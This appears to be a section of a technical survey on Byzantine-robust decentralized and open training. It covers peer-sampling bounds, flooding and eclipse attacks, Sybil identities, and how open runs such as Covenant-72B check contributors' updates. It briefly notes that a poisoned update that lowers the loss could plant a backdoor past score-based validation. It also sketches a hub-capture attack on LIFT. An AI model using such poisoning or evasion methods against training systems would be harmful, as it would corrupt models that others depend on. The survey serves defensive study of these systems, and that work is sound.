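When a server samples phones, one draw per round has to avoid an attacker majority. In RPEL, every honest node makes its own draw. With 800 honest nodes and 500 rounds there are 400,000 draws, and the proof requires all of them to be safe. The server formula already limits the total risk over T draws, so it carries over with T replaced by T·|H|, where |H| is the number of honest nodes. It is enough that

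s ≥ ⌈max{1/(1/2 − b/n)², 3/(b/n)} · ln(4T|H|/(1 − p))⌉ + 2.

As before, p is the required probability that no draw goes wrong. For 1,000 nodes, 20% of them Byzantine, 500 rounds and p = 0.99, the logarithm is ln(160,000,000) = 18.9. The larger term in the braces is 15, so each node has to sample 286 peers.

This bound also keeps b̂/(s + 1) within a constant multiple of the true Byzantine share. A weaker condition in the same paper ensures only that attackers supply less than half of each node's inputs. The table gives both for the same settings.

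| Nodes | Peers for an honest majority | Peers for the full bound | Models sent per round, full bound | Models sent per round, all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80 | 286 | 286,000 | 999,000 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 355 | 35.5 million | 10 billion |
| 1 million | 110 | 389 | 389 million | 1 trillion |

The number of peers per node grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so a network 100 times larger needs only 69 more peers per node. At 100,000 nodes, RPEL sends less than 0.4% as many models as all-to-all exchange.

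But the number of peers is large to begin with. With a 40-megabyte model, a node that contacts 286 peers downloads 11.4 gigabytes per round, which takes 15 minutes at 100 megabits per second. At 1,000 nodes, RPEL still sends 29% as many models as all-to-all exchange. Below about 270 nodes, the full bound requires more peers than the network has.

The requirement that no node ever draws too many attackers may be stricter than necessary. A node whose model is corrupted this way in one round can recover in the next, when that model is only one of s + 1 inputs. In a network of 100,000, one such node would add little to the 20,000 that are already Byzantine. The proof does not take into account either the possible recovery or the small effect of one extra bad node.

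The numbers in the table guarantee that attackers stay a minority in every draw, but not that training converges. The convergence proof also needs a rule with a robustness coefficient κ below 1/6. No rule on s + 1 inputs can have a κ below b̂/(s + 1 − 2b̂), so b̂ must be less than an eighth of the inputs. No rule or sample size can meet this condition when 20% of nodes are Byzantine. For nearest-neighbour mixing, the published formula gives a small enough κ only when b̂ is below about 2% of the inputs.

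### What the experiments tested

The experiments used far fewer peers than the full bound requires. El Mrini and colleagues simulated the random draws to find the largest number of attackers any honest node was likely to meet, and set b̂ to that number. They aggregated with nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean.

| Dataset | Nodes | Byzantine nodes | Peers asked (s) | b̂ | b̂ as a share of inputs |
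|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 7 | 44% |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 6 | 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 43% |

The attackers knew all the honest models and could send a different false model to each node. They reversed their updates, pushed against the honest average, or made small shifts within the honest spread. RPEL reached very high accuracy on MNIST and close to 75% on CIFAR-10 under all three attacks. On CIFAR-10, asking all 19 other nodes gave no better accuracy than asking six, which took about a third of the traffic.

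These are good results for rules that had to tolerate around 40% false inputs, far more than the convergence proof covers. But the networks were small. The full bound would require 476 peers for the MNIST network, which had only 100 nodes. The main CIFAR-10 test also gave the nodes fairly similar data, although El Mrini and colleagues report that RPEL remained robust when they made the data more uneven.

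They also compared RPEL with three methods for fixed networks: CS₊, ClippedGossip with its practical threshold, and the sparse-network version of nearest-neighbour averaging. Each fixed network was random, with enough links to match RPEL's traffic. On MNIST, RPEL was more accurate under small coordinated shifts, and its advantage was largest when nodes had few links. The worst-performing honest node also did consistently better with RPEL. In a sparse random network, some nodes may have mostly Byzantine neighbours for the whole run, whereas in RPEL a node that draws mostly Byzantine peers keeps them for only one round.

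The comparison is a fair test of networks that nobody designed carefully, but it is weaker evidence of how well the fixed-network methods can perform, because sparse random networks may not meet the connectivity conditions those methods need. On the other hand, the attackers' positions were random instead of optimised.

For larger networks, the only evidence is a simulation of the peer draws, without any training. El Mrini and colleagues simulated 100,000 nodes, 10% of them Byzantine, and found that when each node asked 30 peers per round, every honest node kept an honest majority for 200 rounds. The exact binomial probability of at least one draw without an honest majority is about 6% per run, so 30 peers is slightly too few for a 99% guarantee.

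### Where the list of peers comes from

All these calculations assume that a node picks its peers uniformly from the whole network. In a consortium, it can do so from the membership list. In a large open network, nodes join and leave constantly and nobody keeps a complete list. Each node instead keeps a short list of other nodes' identifiers, called its view, and refreshes it by exchanging entries with other nodes. This is called a peer-sampling protocol.

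Even without attackers, a node's selection of peers is not uniformly random at first. *PeerSwap* (2024) notes that a node's view stays strongly correlated with its starting neighbours during the first few exchanges.

Attackers can greatly increase their share of each node's view, its list of known peers, by flooding the exchanges with their own identifiers. Suppose each view is 20% Byzantine and a node rebuilds its view from those of its peers. Honest peers return views that are 20% Byzantine, while Byzantine peers return only Byzantine identifiers, so the new view is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36% Byzantine. If every honest node does the same, the share rises to 59%, 83% and 97% in the next three exchanges.

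*GRANITE* (Belal, Maouche and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two results of such flooding. In a hub attack, Byzantine nodes take up far more than their share of honest nodes' views. In an eclipse attack, they fill a node's view and cut the node off from the honest network. *AUPE* (2026) cites an eclipse attack on Bitcoin's peer sampling as an example. Flooding gives attackers back the advantage that pulling was meant to remove, since a node that chooses its peers from a false list will choose attackers.

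### Peer sampling that resists flooding

Byzantine-tolerant protocols try to stop attackers from gaining influence by sending the same identifiers repeatedly. Brahms, an early one, fills part of each view from a node's history. The node gives every identifier it has ever received a fixed pseudo-random score and keeps those with the lowest scores. Receiving an identifier again does not change its score. The rest of the view comes from recent messages, so attackers can still flood that part. BASALT, a later protocol, uses such scores to choose the entire view.

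These protocols were designed for spreading messages, which only requires honest nodes to stay connected. Belal and colleagues point out that robust aggregation fails if attackers exceed the tolerated number in even one round. BASALT limits the attackers' share only on average. If a view of 20 peers contains 20% attackers on average and the draws are independent, about 3% of views will contain eight or more attackers. With 800 honest nodes, about 26 will have such a view in each round, and each can pass a corrupted model on to others.

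GRANITE, a framework by Belal and colleagues, has two parts. Each node stores every identifier it has encountered and draws its peers from this growing collection. Attackers can add their identifiers quickly, but each identity adds only one entry. In a network with 200 Byzantine and 800 honest nodes, a node that has encountered all the attackers and 100 honest nodes has a collection that is 67% Byzantine. Once it has encountered every node, the share is 20%. Belal and colleagues prove that the excess over this final share shrinks exponentially over time.

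GRANITE also adjusts the robust rule as this share changes. The node estimates the current Byzantine share of its collection, calculates how many attackers its next draw might contain, and sets the filter accordingly. It discards many models at first and fewer later, when more of them are likely to be honest.

In tests with uneven data, GRANITE trained successfully with up to 30% Byzantine nodes that attacked both the models and the peer sampling. It used up to nine times fewer links than the theory of the underlying rules requires. This is the most relevant evidence for RPEL's assumption, because most other work tests peer sampling and model training separately. Storing every identifier also takes little memory. At 32 bytes each, 100,000 identifiers take up 3.2 megabytes, compared with 40 megabytes for one model.

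In *AUPE*, each node counts how often it receives each identifier and is less likely to use those it has received more often. In simulations with 10,000 nodes, 26% of them malicious, the attackers' share of honest nodes' views settled at the same 26%.

Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Reveillere (2026), in *Hopper*, found a way around this defence. The attackers behave normally until all identifiers have built up similar high counts, then start flooding. Suppose every identifier has arrived 1,000 times and Byzantine ones then begin to arrive ten times per round instead of once. After ten rounds, Byzantine identifiers have a count of 1,100 and the others 1,010, so the node treats them almost alike. In a simulation with 20% attackers who waited 10,000 rounds, their share of views under AUPE jumped to about 68%.

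Hopper halves all its counts whenever its memory fills up, so recent arrivals matter more. It reduced the peak within a few hundred rounds, but views remained more Byzantine than the network in most settings:

| Byzantine share of the network | Average Byzantine share of views with Hopper |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 40% | 70% |

A node that chooses training peers from these views has to plan for the attacker shares in the right-hand column. With 20% attackers in a network of 1,000, RPEL's condition for an honest majority would then require 134 peers instead of 80. With 30% attackers, their share of each view would be so close to half that sampling could not reliably keep them in the minority. Hopper's test views also held only 20 identifiers, fewer than the 80 or 134 peers required. Mukam and colleagues leave tests with actual applications to future work.

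In *LIFT*, Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues (2026) studied networks that promote a few random nodes to hubs, which every other node contacts. The federated learning system HEAL uses such hubs to aggregate models. In the original hub protocol, Elevator, coordinated attackers with 2% of the nodes could capture every hub. LIFT lets the network settle and then replaces the hubs. All honest nodes feed the current hubs' identifiers into the same random number generator, so they all choose the same new hubs. In simulations, LIFT withstood up to 10% Byzantine nodes.

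This design has a gap, because attackers who have captured the hubs also control the input to the generator. Suppose they have 100 of 1,000 nodes and there are five hubs. There are about 75 million ways for them to choose the first five hubs from their own nodes. One random draw in 110,000 would make all five new hubs Byzantine, so several hundred of those choices would give that result, and the attackers can find them by trial on their own computers. Legheraba and colleagues model four attacks, but not this one. Their abstract specifies a cryptographically secure generator, while the version they describe uses Java's default one, but the attack would work with either.

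### When identities are free

Even a perfect peer sampler selects attackers in proportion to their share of all identities. If a network has 1,000 honest nodes and someone registers another 1,000 identities from one computer, a fair sample is half Byzantine on average. RPEL then has no safe sample size, and the Byzantine share of the identifiers GRANITE collects settles at 50% or more.

None of these protocols prevents an attacker from creating fake identities. Mukam and colleagues assume that computational puzzles or a similar limit keep them out. Legheraba and colleagues assume that each node has a random identifier it cannot choose. Belal and colleagues take the Byzantine fraction as given. *RAPTEE* (2022) describes Brahms as designed for systems prone to such attacks, but according to Mukam and colleagues, Brahms also depends on puzzles or rate limits. Puzzles make identities harder to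 create, but a puzzle that a phone can solve in reasonable time is easy for an attacker with rented servers.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) proposes SybilWall, a defence against fake identities in training. Nodes pass on the histories of models they have received, so each node can take account of models from beyond its immediate neighbours. This can limit the effect of a group of fake nodes spread across a network, but it does not limit how many an attacker can create.

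This leaves RPEL with a narrow range of uses. Networks with reliable identities, such as hospital consortia, are usually small enough for every member to exchange models with all the others. RPEL greatly reduces communication in networks of many thousands of nodes, but someone has to verify who may join them. A company that verifies the phones running its app could do this, but it would probably also run a server.

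### Open training runs that check the work

Several projects train language models over the internet with unvetted contributors. They can do so because the training data are public, which lets others check any contributor's work.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol that checks gradients by recomputing them:

1. A public random seed determines which examples each peer must use. The peer computes its gradient and publishes a hash of it, which commits it to the result.
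2. The peers divide the gradient into sections. Each peer combines everyone's values for one section, using centred clipping to limit the harm from false ones.
3. After each step, the peers jointly generate a random number that picks some of them as validators and assigns each one a peer to check.
4. The validator recomputes that peer's gradient from the same examples and compares the hashes. If they differ, it makes an accusation.
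5. All the other peers then repeat the calculation. They ban the accused peer if it cheated and the accuser if it did not.

An attacker cannot know in advance when a validator will check it. If ten of 100 peers are checked at each step and at least half of the validators are honest, an attacker that cheats at every step has at most an 8% chance of going undetected for 50 steps and a 0.6% chance for 100. However, a tenth of the peers must spend each step checking instead of training. Comparing hashes also requires honest peers' computers to produce exactly the same numbers.

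The peers check the combined sections with a separate random test, so no participant has to be trusted. Gorbunov and colleagues proved that the method converges when fewer than half of the peers are Byzantine. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on the language model ALBERT-large. In the ALBERT-large test, almost half the peers were malicious. They also proposed a heuristic defence against attackers who create fake identities but have limited computing power.

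Larger runs have since used checks that need less computation. In mid-2025, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) cited a one-billion-parameter model from the Templar project as a demonstration of training with untrusted contributors. By March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues had trained a 72-billion-parameter model, *Covenant-72B* (2026), on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), in what they describe as the largest collaborative run of its kind. Earlier large runs, such as the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1, had accepted only approved participants.

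At least 70 peers contributed to Covenant-72B, each expected to have eight or more Nvidia B200 processors. Its checking system, Gauntlet, scores peers' updates without repeating their calculations. A validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying a peer's update, and gives the peer a higher score the more the loss falls. The validator tests only some peers each round and keeps a running ranking.

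Gauntlet also assigns each peer its own share of the data. If an update improves the model more on random text than on the peer's assigned text, the peer gets a negative score, because it has probably copied another peer's update. The system uses at most 20 updates per round and scales them relative to their median length, so that no single update dominates. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates and the validator accepted 16.9.

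The resulting model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which had about twice as much training data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, compares it to a good model of 2023 or 2024. Covenant-72B therefore shows that open participation can work at a substantial scale, although the report does not measure how well the run would have withstood a determined attack. Scoring updates is also a weaker check than recomputing them, because an update that lowers the loss and plants a backdoor could earn a high score, whereas a validator that recomputed it would detect the difference.

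In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) opened a training run to many more people by splitting the model into seven stages, so that a contributor could train one stage on a single consumer graphics card. Over 40 days, 330 contributor nodes helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model. A central service run by the company Pluralis checks each contributor's software package before admitting the contributor. Only Pluralis's own machines average the results, and they use an ordinary weighted average, so an altered node that got past the software check could do serious harm.

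Agora relies on the company as a trusted party, and Covenant-72B relies on the validator. The design by Gorbunov and colleagues is the only one of the three that needs no trusted party.

Checking each peer's work also makes fake identities less useful to an attacker. A fake peer in Covenant-72B has to submit useful updates to be accepted, and producing them takes expensive hardware. An attacker who registers 1,000 names but can do the work of only one peer gains little from the other 999.

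### Why private data rule this out

Every check above requires shared data, which clients in federated learning cannot provide. A validator would need a hospital's patient records to recompute its gradient. Gauntlet's validator needs copies of both the assigned and unassigned data to compare an update's effect on them. Gorbunov and colleagues state this requirement and give the heterogeneity error floor as the reason.

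Scoring updates on public data is still possible, but it penalises honest clients with unusual data, such as the children's hospital. Belal and colleagues reject performance checks for this reason.

Contributors to the open runs also train on data assigned to them. A hospital chooses its own records, so an attacker there can train correctly on false data. Even an exact recomputation would then confirm the result, because the calculation was correct.
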